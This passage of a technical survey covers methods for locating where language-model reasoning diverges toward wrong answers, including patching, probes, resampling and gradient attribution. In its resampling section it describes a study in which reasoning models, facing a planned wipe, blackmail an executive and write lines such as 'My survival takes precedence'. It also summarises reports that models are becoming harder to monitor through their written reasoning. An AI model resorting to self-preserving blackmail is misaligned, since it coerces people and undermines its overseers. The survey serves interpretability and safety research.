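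They measured the result with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions with and without reasoning, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. Patching lowered the divergence from 0.387 to 0.242 on average. Patching in activations from reasoning about a different problem still lowered it to 0.259, achieving 88 per cent of that reduction. Random activations did not produce a similar improvement, even though the researchers selected the best heads for those too.

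So most of what the patched activations transferred was not the solution to the problem. It may have been something more general, such as the fact that a number should come next or that the model had been reasoning. The effect of patching on a second measure, the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of its strongest competitor, depended more on which problem the activations came from. Activations from the same problem recovered 18 per cent of the difference in this gap, while activations from another problem recovered 10 per cent.

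A general signal of this kind would appear in both successful and failed runs that reason step by step, so it couldn't explain why they differ. The method is also slow for long runs. On one GPU, patching all the heads for a single source token took about 30 seconds, so a 1,000-token run would take over eight hours, even with this very small model.

### States the network would not normally produce

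Patching combines parts of two computations in a way the network may never produce by itself. If a run has just written "Yangon" and a researcher replaces the state at that word with one from "Naypyidaw", the next token will fit Naypyidaw while the text still contains "Yangon". Any change in the run's outcome may come from the correct information in the new state or from the conflict between that state and the text.

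*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) illustrates how hard it can be to distinguish these effects. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, using one prompt for step-by-step reasoning and another for only the answer. They then copied the state of a single reasoning token to the end of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue. They repeated this for every reasoning token and about half of the layers.

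Llama answered 8.7 per cent of the problems correctly without reasoning and 84.6 per cent with it. At least one patch produced the correct answer for 99.5 per cent of the problems, including most of those the model had originally got wrong with reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a failed chain of thought can still contain the information needed to solve the problem.

But requiring only one successful patch per problem is a weak test, since a chain of thought with 150 tokens allows more than 2,000 patches. Some successes also didn't depend on the content of the copied state. When the researchers replaced the copied states in successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7 per cent of the patches still led to the correct answer.

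A patch may also work by making the model start reasoning again. Many patched models wrote out a new solution despite the instruction to give only an answer. States from verbs and from names of people or objects worked better than states from numbers in calculations, and states from the first quarter of the reasoning worked better than those from the last. We would expect this if the patch restarted the reasoning, because early tokens come before most of the calculation. If so, the correct answer came from a new attempt and was not hidden in the failed one.

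A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), labels each state in three late layers by whether patching it produces the correct answer, and again includes states from failed reasoning. Both studies patch states between prompts with different instructions, so they show what a state can do in another context, which may not be what it did in its original run.

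### Probes that detect errors

Probes don't create off-distribution states because they only read activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the final state of a chain of thought to predict whether its answer was wrong. They used 100 competition maths problems for training and 200 others for testing. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong run gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the test problems, the AUROC for the other models was between 0.72 and 0.85.

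The runs in this comparison come from different problems, so the probe can score well just by detecting which problems are hard. To control for difficulty, the researchers sampled five runs for each of 50 problems and compared the correct and wrong runs of the same problem.

| Model | Mean error score, wrong runs | Mean error score, correct runs | Gap in standard deviations | Problems with both outcomes |
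|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 24 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a gap of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, so the probe for Qwen2.5-3B seems to lose most of its accuracy when the problem stays the same. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the gap had the opposite sign but was not statistically significant.

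Yuan, Su and colleagues argue that models detect their errors but conceal them. Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for correct ones. A probe on the hidden state after the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier using that step's words reached only 0.59. They take this gap to mean that the hidden state contains information missing from the text.

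This can't be literally true, because the network computes its hidden states from the text. The probe read a state that already reflected the problem and the network's processing of it, while the classifier only counted the words in one step. The gap shows that the network extracts more from the text than a word count does, and much of that extra information may concern the problem's difficulty.

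### Attempts to repair the errors

The same researchers tried four ways to use the error signal, and none helped much. In one, they sampled 12 runs of Qwen2.5-3B and kept the run with the lowest error score. This gave 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 per cent for a random run and 75 per cent for the most common answer. A probe that picked a correct run whenever there was one would have reached 88 per cent.

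Yuan, Su and colleagues describe the error signal as "diagnostic, not causal", but a signal only has to diagnose errors accurately to be useful for choosing among finished runs. The poor result suggests that the probe is not very good at telling apart runs of the same problem, as the difficulty control had already indicated.

Asking the model to revise its answers lowered accuracy from 60 to 57 per cent. Even when the researchers requested a revision only for answers they knew to be wrong, it rose by just one point. They also removed the probe's error direction from the activations during generation:

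h′ = h − α(h · w)w

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of length 1 in the error direction, and α sets the strength. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points for the 3B model and 4 points for the 7B model, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points.

Finally, they patched between runs of the same problem, using problems that had both correct and wrong runs. They copied states from a correct run into a new run, either replacing the new run's own states or blending the two.

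| Intervention | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Replace with the correct run's state | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Blend, 30% from the correct run | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Blend, 50% from the correct run | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The researchers conclude that the patches destroy the model's reasoning because the copied states don't fit the surrounding computation. This explanation is likely correct for the equal blend, which did far worse than either the original or the fully replaced state. An average of two states from different texts may not resemble any state the network normally produces, so its failure is weak evidence of what caused the original error.

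Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47. However, all the 7B results are multiples of one fifteenth, so the rise could be two more correct answers out of 15. The experiment is too small to show whether the direction affects the outcome.

### Prediction and explanation

A state can predict failure without contributing to it. Suppose a run contains the line "7 × 8 = 54", and a feature in the later layers becomes active because the line is wrong. A probe could use this feature to predict a wrong answer. Suppressing the feature would leave the 54 in the text, and could make failure more likely if the model relies on the feature to correct the mistake.

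To show that a state helps cause failure, a researcher has to change the state while keeping the text fixed, then sample many continuations to measure whether the chance of failure, V_t, changes. A state that passes this test explains how the text so far affects the outcome. But it only partly explains why two runs differ, because the difference in state comes entirely from the tokens sampled earlier.

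Neither Akarlar nor Yuan, Su and colleagues convincingly establish such an effect, but their failed repairs don't rule one out. A probe finds a direction that separates correct from wrong runs, but later layers may use a different one. A real cause may also be spread over several layers and positions, so changing only one layer or position has little effect.

Probes may still help researchers decide where to look. If the error score rises sharply after a sentence, a researcher can continue the run many times from just before and just after that sentence to check whether the chance of failure rose too.

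## Finding the deciding steps by resampling the text

*Resampling* means cutting a run at some point and letting the model continue from there many times. If 12 of 30 continuations fail, the estimated outcome probability V_t is 0.4. If 27 of 30 fail after a cut one sentence later, the estimate is 0.9, and the added sentence is probably a fork.

Resampling needs no access to activations and, like V_t itself, accounts for later corrections.

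### The Forking Paths algorithm

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a systematic version of this method and applied it to GPT-3.5. It has four steps:

1. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding, called the *base path*. At each position, the software records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.
2. At each position, the software takes every token with a probability of at least 5 per cent, appends it to the base path so far, and has the model write 30 continuations.
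3. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. The software averages the results for the different tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

For a yes/no outcome, the last step applies the earlier averaging formula for V_(t−1), with estimated outcome probabilities in place of the true ones. The forward pass gives the token probabilities exactly, so only the outcome probabilities after each token must be estimated from samples. For a question with several possible answers, the same calculation gives a probability for each answer.

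One question in the study required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born on June 19, 1967, and almost all continuations then ended with her name. When the token was "Robin" instead, the final answers were completely different. The model's next step contained another false statement, that Mia Sara had appeared in the film in question, but this had little effect because the answer was already settled.

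Some forks were in less obvious places. In a maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether an opening bracket or the word "by" followed "weekly consumption".

To find forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues fitted a statistical model that detects abrupt changes along the base path. They found at least one change in 63 per cent of questions about joining the last letters of names, 43 per cent of MMLU questions, and around 30 per cent of questions in two maths sets and a trivia set. They found changes in only 7 per cent of short stories and in none of the coin-flip questions.

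A second analysis asked how likely a run is to stay on a path like the base path. Let h(t) be the total probability of the alternative tokens at position t that would change the distribution of answers by more than a threshold. The chance of avoiding all such tokens is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

If h is 1 per cent at each of 200 positions, the chance of avoiding every such token is 13 per cent. For a question with two possible answers, the main threshold is a shift of 42 percentage points. The average chance of avoiding all shifts of this size ranged from 13 per cent on MMLU to 33 per cent on one of the maths sets. The paper prints the formula for this chance as one minus the product of the h values, but that would rise during a run, whereas the plotted values fall.

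For the coin-flip questions it was 20 per cent, although the base paths had no abrupt changes. This suggests that many unlikely tokens, spread over the run, could each have changed the answer, so a researcher looking for one large jump would miss them.

The 5 per cent cut-off also hides rare forks. In the earlier example, where a fatal slip had a probability of 1 per cent, the algorithm would never try the slip, and the model would appear to succeed every time.

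### Sampling noise that looks like a fork

The standard error of each estimate follows from the earlier formula for rates. A jump is the difference between two estimates, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. Suppose a researcher cuts a run at 250 points and the true chance of failure is 0.4 at every point. The table shows how many of the 249 steps between neighbouring points would still appear to change that chance by at least 20 percentage points.

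| Continuations per point | Standard error of an estimate | Standard error of a jump | False jumps of 20 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.122 | 0.173 | 51 |
| 30 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 37 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0 |

With 30 continuations, sampling noise would make a run without any forks seem to have dozens. The noise is somewhat smaller if the software tries several tokens at a position, because each token has its own 30 continuations.

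*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) showed the same effect in real data. With 1,000 continuations at every token of a base path, the chances of the different answers changed smoothly except at a few forks. With 20 continuations at every second token, a hundredth as many samples, the forks were hard to tell from the noise. As the number of continuations grew, the disagreement between independent sets of samples fell almost exactly as the standard-error formula predicts. Most of the fluctuation in the curves made from fewer samples therefore came from sampling rather than from the model being sensitive to every token.

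Accurate estimates require generating many tokens. The original analysis of GPT-3.5 used about a million tokens, or $2, for each base path. Reasoning models write much longer responses. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the average response had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations at each sentence would produce 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens if they average half the length of the response. Resampling at every token would take nearly 900 million.

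*Forking Fast* reduces the computation needed by relying on neighbouring points usually having similar outcome probabilities. It first finds sudden changes in these probabilities and divides the run into segments between them. Within each segment, it averages each point with its neighbours, giving the closest ones the most weight. It chooses its settings by testing how well they predict held-out samples.

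Bigelow and colleagues tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, using 1.77 billion tokens in total. For the model resampled token by token, 30 continuations at every fourth token with smoothing gave estimates about as accurate as 100 without it. They could reduce the total number of continuations to an eighth with only a small increase in error, for example by using 15 at every fourth token instead of 30 at every token.

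At the largest forks, where accuracy matters most, smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw samples. Wide spacing is also a problem because a fork may lie between two of the chosen points. Near forks, the error more than doubled when the spacing went from 4 to 16 tokens. It might be sensible to use the method with fewer samples to find passages that may contain forks, then take several hundred samples around each one.

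### Different routes to the same answer

Researchers can classify a run by the outcome probabilities along it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* does this for sixteen open-weight models on three maths benchmarks and one benchmark of science questions. At every sixteenth token of a run, it samples 16 continuations to estimate the probability of each possible answer. A run of 240 tokens has 16 such points, including the start, and needs 256 continuations. Doubling the run's length roughly doubles the number of continuations and roughly quadruples the number of tokens generated, because the continuations get longer too.

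The paper distinguishes four kinds of failed run. In the first, the correct answer is never the most likely one. In an "escape", it is the most likely answer at the start but not at the end. In a "failed rescue", it becomes the most likely answer during the run but does not remain so. In a "stochastic miss", it is still the most likely answer at the end of the reasoning, but the model samples a wrong one. An attribution graph for the final answer token would miss the point in an escape or a failed rescue where the correct answer stopped being the most likely.

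Entropy does not show which answer is most likely. A model that gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1 has the same entropy as one with the probabilities reversed. When the researchers matched runs of different models on the same question by how their entropy changed, the matched runs still often differed in which answer was most likely.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. Suppose two answers have constant probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and we sample 16 continuations at each step. The more common answer in the sample would change at 58 per cent of the steps, counting ties as a separate case. The same noise makes runs seem to change course more often than they do.

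The researchers found that most variation in these measures lies within a combination of model and benchmark. For instance, the average number of answers still in contention had a standard deviation of 1.09 within combinations, compared with 0.53 between models and 0.32 between benchmarks. But they took only one run per question, so the 1.09 includes differences between questions as well as sampling noise, and it doesn't show how much repeated runs of one prompt differ.

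### Measuring the effect of a sentence

Resampling from each sentence takes less compute than resampling from each token, and a sentence more often expresses a complete step of reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues resampled 20 runs of a distilled DeepSeek model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten maths problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its most likely answer was at first 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary.

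An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has by then chosen a good approach but not yet carried it out. Across the 20 runs, the older method gave the most importance to sentences that calculate something, while resampling gave more to sentences that make a plan or express doubt about earlier steps. Many calculations matter for the answer but follow almost automatically from the plan.

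Comparing the outcome before and after a sentence can still understate its effect, because the model may write an equivalent sentence in most of the continuations. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations that begin with a different idea. Let S_i be the original sentence, T_i the one that replaces it, and A the final answer. The *counterfactual importance* of the sentence is

importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A | S_i) ]

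where ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. To judge this, a separate model turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different if their vectors are less similar than the median pair in the data.

Suppose the model writes some version of the sentence in 80 per cent of continuations, and fails in 30 per cent of those continuations and 80 per cent of the others. The chance of failure is 0.4 before the sentence and 0.3 after it, a KL divergence of only 0.02. Comparing continuations that contain some version of the sentence with those that don't gives a divergence of 0.53.

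A sentence with high counterfactual importance does not necessarily explain why runs differ. By the variance formula for a two-way choice, the idea in this example contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.04 to the variance in outcomes. If the model included it in 99 per cent of continuations, its counterfactual importance would still be 0.53, but it would contribute only about 0.0025 to the variance, because almost every run, successful or failed, would contain it.

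### Ideas that return after removal

A model can also leave out an idea at first and come back to it a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a *resilience* score. They have the model write a new continuation starting at the chosen sentence, then search it for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If that sentence is similar enough, they cut the text there and resample again. The score is the number of times the idea returns before a continuation leaves it out.

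Their stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A | S_i) ]

The study applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe the assistant at 5 pm. It tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. For each model, it used 20 runs that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. Another model sorted the endings into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

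The reasoning often contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These were easy to remove, with resilience scores of about 1 to 4, the lowest of any sentence type. Their importance++ was also very low, at about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible outcomes, each with a probability near one half, this would be a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had higher importance++, although the simpler measure had shown little difference between sentence types.

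Values this low are hard to measure. Even if two true probabilities were equal, estimating each from 100 continuations would produce an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance, unless the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Either the researchers pooled many continuations, or the outcome was already nearly certain at many of these points, in which case a different sentence could not have changed it much.

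The high score for plans could also result from selecting runs by what happens later. Continuations that never mention a plan to blackmail Kyle include some in which the model chose a different course for an unrelated reason. Those would rarely end in blackmail even if the planning sentence had no effect. Selecting runs this way can therefore make a sentence seem more important than it is.

Macar and colleagues conclude that statements about survival are mostly rationalisations, but they call this a null finding and don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation as a motive. That caution is necessary because every continuation still follows the emails about the planned wipe. If those emails cause the model to protect its existence, removing a sentence about survival doesn't remove the cause.

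### Sentences the model would not have written

Researchers can insert sentences instead of removing them. The inserted text may not fit what the model would normally do, a problem similar to that of patched activations. An edit is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it from the same prefix.

To compare the two approaches, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing ideas such as doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning before blackmail. They wrote some themselves and took others from different models or other runs of the same model. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences and chose those with the intended meaning.

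The first three kinds of sentence changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. The on-policy sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The researchers also classified how the text changed immediately after each insertion.

| Source of the sentence | Ignored | Acknowledged, but same plan | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
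| Another run of the same model | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Sampled from the same prefix | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

In one case, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a sentence about Kyle's passcode, and the model went on to discuss his keycard. Models ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as insertions like this one, but changed their plans only slightly more often. So the models' immediate reactions don't fully account for the on-policy sentences' much larger effect on blackmail.

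An on-policy sentence also tends to be more specific to the situation than a general expression of doubt, which may partly explain the difference. Either way, a handwritten edit with no effect is weak evidence that an idea doesn't matter, since the same idea might matter in the model's own words.

### Influences that build up gradually

Some influences change a model's answer without a clear point where the runs diverge. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions for which the hint raised the frequency of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they found a run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

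They then copied the first sentence of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences, with no single sentence accounting for most of the increase. The hint seemed to bias many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen the hint.

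Some increase was inevitable because all the chosen runs ended with the hinted answer. By the last sentence, a run's text usually makes its answer very likely, whether or not there was a hint. Runs that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would therefore be a useful comparison. The gradual shape of the increase is more informative because it shows that the deciding step need not be a single sentence.

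When effects are small and scattered, researchers can combine many runs. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant. They used eight prompts with variable decisions and changed only the applicant's name, to suggest a different ethnicity or gender. For each version they took 500 runs, but resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and calculated the average effect of each group:

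Effect(C) = average of (V after the sentence − V before it), over all sentences in group C

Here V is the probability of a decision to interview. A single continuation gives almost no information about one sentence, but the average over 500 sentences has a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points.

Sentences calling the applicant overqualified were among those that most reduced the chance of an interview. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect on the outcome, because the earlier text had already determined it. Comparing successful and failed runs by the sentences they contain would greatly overestimate the effect of such a conclusion.

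The effects also helped to explain bias. The model's decisions differed most between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a White man. Sentences more common with one set of names than the other tended to shift decisions in the direction of this difference, though the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect. This regression did not use resampling, so if its sentence groups included concluding sentences, it could attribute to them decisions that the model had already made.

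### From the text to the network

Resampling can locate the token at which the model settled on Mia Sara, but it can't identify the features that made "Mia" likely or explain why the model didn't correct itself later. Two different internal computations with the same next-token probabilities would give the same resampling results. An attribution graph could help explain the choice between "Mia" and "Robin" once resampling has shown that this choice matters. For the hinted questions, there is no obvious token to analyze this way, because the hint's influence is spread over the whole text.

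Bogdan and colleagues used attention to look for a link between resampling results and the network's internal activity. They found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often ones that state plans or express doubt. The sentences that received the most attention from these heads also tended to have larger effects in resampling, but the average correlation was only 0.22.

They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. In the base-16 problem, this connected sentence 12, where the model decided to check its first answer, to a later sentence pointing out the conflict between 20 and 19. The average correlation with the resampling results was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some difference is expected because blocking attention measures a direct effect, while resampling includes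 everything that follows. Blocking attention can also put the network in a state it would not normally reach.

Another difficulty is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text before any further training. Some changes to a model's architecture also increase this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity. OpenAI also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help people monitor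 AI systems are weakening.

Resampling would still estimate outcome probabilities correctly for such models, because it counts how runs end and doesn't rely on the reasons given in the text. But shorter text has fewer points to resample from, and the sentence where runs diverge may not show why they did. If the answer is a single token and is determined before the model writes anything, only the forward pass on the prompt is left to study. Circuit tools are best suited to this case.

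## Tracing the chance of an outcome to internal features

An attribution graph explains the score of one token, but most outcomes depend on hundreds or thousands of tokens. Two methods from 2026 attribute a whole text at once for long chains of thought. Both trace the text to earlier words rather than features, but they show how much explaining more than one token at a time can add.

### Attributing a finished text

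Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced AttriCoT, which divides the prompt and response into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, runs the network on the shortened text, and records the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. A linear model then gives each unit a score for its effect on every later one. With one removal at a time, the score is essentially

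log P(later unit | full prefix) − log P(later unit | prefix without the earlier unit)

The method takes little compute because the model generates no new text. For the average response in Bogdan and colleagues' data, it needs roughly 150 forward passes instead of 14,400 continuations.

To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed up to a fifth of the earlier units, most important first, and measured how far the log-probability of later units fell. Across four models and five sets of problems, AttriCoT's rankings caused larger falls than those from Bogdan and colleagues' masking method in 19 of 20 comparisons. The scores also showed that the models relied heavily on the question in the first steps, then less, then more again in the middle or later part of the response, perhaps because they were checking an answer against the question.

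DeltaTrace, from Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, attributes a stored response to words in the prompt. It replaces the chosen words with end-of-text markers and measures the change in the log-probability of the whole response y:

ΔF = log P(y | original prompt) − log P(y | masked prompt)

DeltaTrace then works backwards through the network to divide ΔF among the masked words. Shares calculated from ordinary derivatives would not add up to ΔF, because derivatives are exact only for tiny changes. Suppose a component squares its input, and masking lowers the input from 3 to 1. The output falls from 9 to 1, but the derivative at 3 is 6, which predicts a fall of 12. DeltaTrace uses the slope between the two points, 4, which gives the correct fall of 8. Each word gets a positive or negative share, and the shares sum exactly to ΔF. One test masked the highest-ranked words first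 and measured how quickly the response became improbable. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 sets of tasks with Qwen3-8B.

Both methods cover the whole response, but they analyze the probability of a text that already exists. Wei and colleagues therefore call their approach "local" and contrast it with resampling, a way to study a distribution.

The probability of a failed text can rise without any change in the chance of failure. An activation that favours the bad token in the earlier fork makes a failed run that began with that token more probable. The increase is the same whether the token leads to failure 70 per cent of the time or no more often than its alternative.

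Averaging over many runs doesn't solve this. The average of ΔF over runs sampled from the original prompt is the KL divergence between the distributions of runs with and without the masked words. It measures how much those words change what the model writes, including changes of wording that don't affect the answer, so a calculation meant to explain an outcome has to include that outcome.

### The gradient of an outcome probability

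Let h be the activation of a feature, and let R be 1 if a finished run has the outcome and 0 otherwise, so that V_0 is the average of R. The gradient of V_0 with respect to h is the rate at which the outcome probability changes as h changes. Backpropagation computes gradients by passing derivatives back through the network, but it can't pass them through a sampled token. A tiny change in h usually leaves the token unchanged and occasionally swaps it for another, so the token has no useful derivative with respect to h.

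The probabilities of the runs do change smoothly, however. Since the derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P,

∇V_0 = Σ R(y) ∇P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x) R(y) ∇log P(y | x) = E[R ∇log P(y | x)]

This is the score-function identity. Researchers can estimate the right-hand side by sampling runs, computing the gradient of each run's log-probability, and averaging the gradients with weight 1 for runs that have the outcome and 0 for the rest. Reinforcement learning uses the same formula, under the name REINFORCE, to update a model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the gradient is with respect to an activation.

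In the fork example, suppose that h shifts the log-odds of the bad token one for one, and that the odds are currently even. The model takes the bad token and fails in 35 per cent of runs, and takes the good token and fails in 5 per cent. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the bad token and −0.5 for the good one. If h affects no later token, the gradient of the error rate is

0.35 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.15

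Raising h by 0.1 would therefore raise the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points. If the chance of a wrong answer were 0.4 after either token, h would have the same effect on the token scores, but the two terms would be equal and the gradient would be 0.

The identity also partly supports the claim that explaining enough runs would explain the distribution. Dividing both sides by V_0 shows that the average of ∇log P over the failed runs equals ∇V_0 / V_0, which is 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 in this example. A single failed run gives either 0.5 or −0.5, depending on its first token. Gradients from many failed runs can therefore explain the failure rate, provided the runs are a fair sample of failures and each gradient covers the entire text.

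### Noise in the estimate

The average of ∇log P over all runs is zero because the probabilities of all runs always sum to 1. Researchers can therefore subtract a constant, called a baseline, from R without changing the expected gradient. *ARCA* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains that a baseline reduces the variance as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled token. In the fork example, subtracting the average error rate of 0.4 lowers the standard deviation of one run's estimate from 0.28 to 0.19. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 0.02, small enough to detect a gradient of 0.15.

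Estimates from real runs are noisier because h can affect many tokens unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the model later makes 100 choices between equally likely synonyms, and h influences each as strongly as it does the first token. The gradient of the error rate is still 0.15, but the standard deviation rises to about 2.5. The standard error for 100 runs is then 0.25, and reducing it to 0.015 would take about 27,000 runs.

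This is a version of a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a long response receives one final reward, it is still hard to know which tokens were responsible. Training methods often apply the same reward to every token and rely on a huge number of runs to average out the noise.

A better weight for each token is its *advantage*, the difference between the expected outcome after that token and the expected outcome before it. Liang and colleagues show that this equals the average difference between taking one action and taking another drawn from the model's own distribution. For an outcome probability, the advantage is simply V_t − V_(t−1), so

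∇V_0 = E[Σ_t (V_t − V_(t−1)) ∇log P(y_t | prefix)]

Resampling estimates the first factor, and the forward pass that produced the token gives the second. The synonyms drop out because they don't change V_t. In the fork example, the factors are ±0.3 and ±0.5 with matching signs, so every run gives exactly 0.15 and the noise disappears.

This saving requires estimating V_t along each run. The same formula works with sentences in place of tokens, so it could use sentence-level resampling data.

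### A gradient of the mean does not explain the spread

An activation can change the average error rate without causing runs to differ. The total variance, V_0(1 − V_0), has the gradient (1 − 2V_0)∇V_0. In the fork example, this gradient is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so raising h makes the outcomes slightly more variable.

This increase comes entirely from the variance within the two branches, not from the fork between them. If p is the probability of the bad token, the variance within the branches is 0.21p + 0.09(1 − p). It grows with p because the bad branch is less predictable, and its gradient is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03. The variance between the branches is 0.36p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, so its gradient there is zero.

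A feature can also be important to the fork when its gradient is zero. Suppose that removing the feature lowers the log-odds of the bad token by 3, so that the model chooses that token in only 5 per cent of runs. The variance between branches then falls from 0.09 to 0.016, although a tiny change in the feature's activation has almost no effect on that variance. A researcher has to decide whether to explain the mean, the total variance or the part of the variance due to a particular choice, and whether a small change in the feature is the right comparison.

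### Integrated Policy Gradient

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, apply the score-function approach to language models' reasoning. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, scores either single entries of the residual stream, which they call neurons, or sparse autoencoder features. It has four steps:

1. The model samples a group of three or five runs for each question, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.8.
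2. The software gives each run a reward, either for a correct answer or from a separate model that rates answers. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get a weight A.
3. It scales the activations in one layer from zero up to their actual values in ten steps, and computes the gradient of each token's log-probability at each step.
4. It multiplies these gradients by A and by the activation, sums over tokens, and averages over steps, runs and questions.

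With α as the scaling factor, the score of component i on one question is

IPG_i = Σ_t h_(t,i) ∫₀¹ E[A · ∂log P(y_t | prefix; αh_t) / ∂h_(t,i)] dα

Comparing runs of the same question prevents a component from getting a high score just for being active on easy questions, which could happen with some of the error-detecting probes.

The main models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the Qwen model, setting the highest-scoring features to zero reduced accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 63.0 to 28.8 per cent. Setting random features to zero reduced it only to 59.8 per cent. Zeroing the highest-scoring features also lowered the score on a general test of following instructions from 12.1 to 10.8, but this was a smaller drop than with random features, so the effect was fairly specific to reasoning.

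The researchers also strengthened the selected neurons and compared the results with those of three older attribution methods. For the older methods, they sampled runs, kept the text fixed, and attributed the log-probability of the answer tokens. This is nearly a direct comparison between explaining a text and explaining an outcome. The table gives the Qwen model's accuracy in per cent. AIME 2024 is a competition with 30 problems.

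| Neurons strengthened | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| Random | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, fixed text | 82.9 | 64.4 | 13.3 | 29.3 |
| Neuron Shapley, fixed text | 83.5 | 64.8 | 13.3 | 30.3 |
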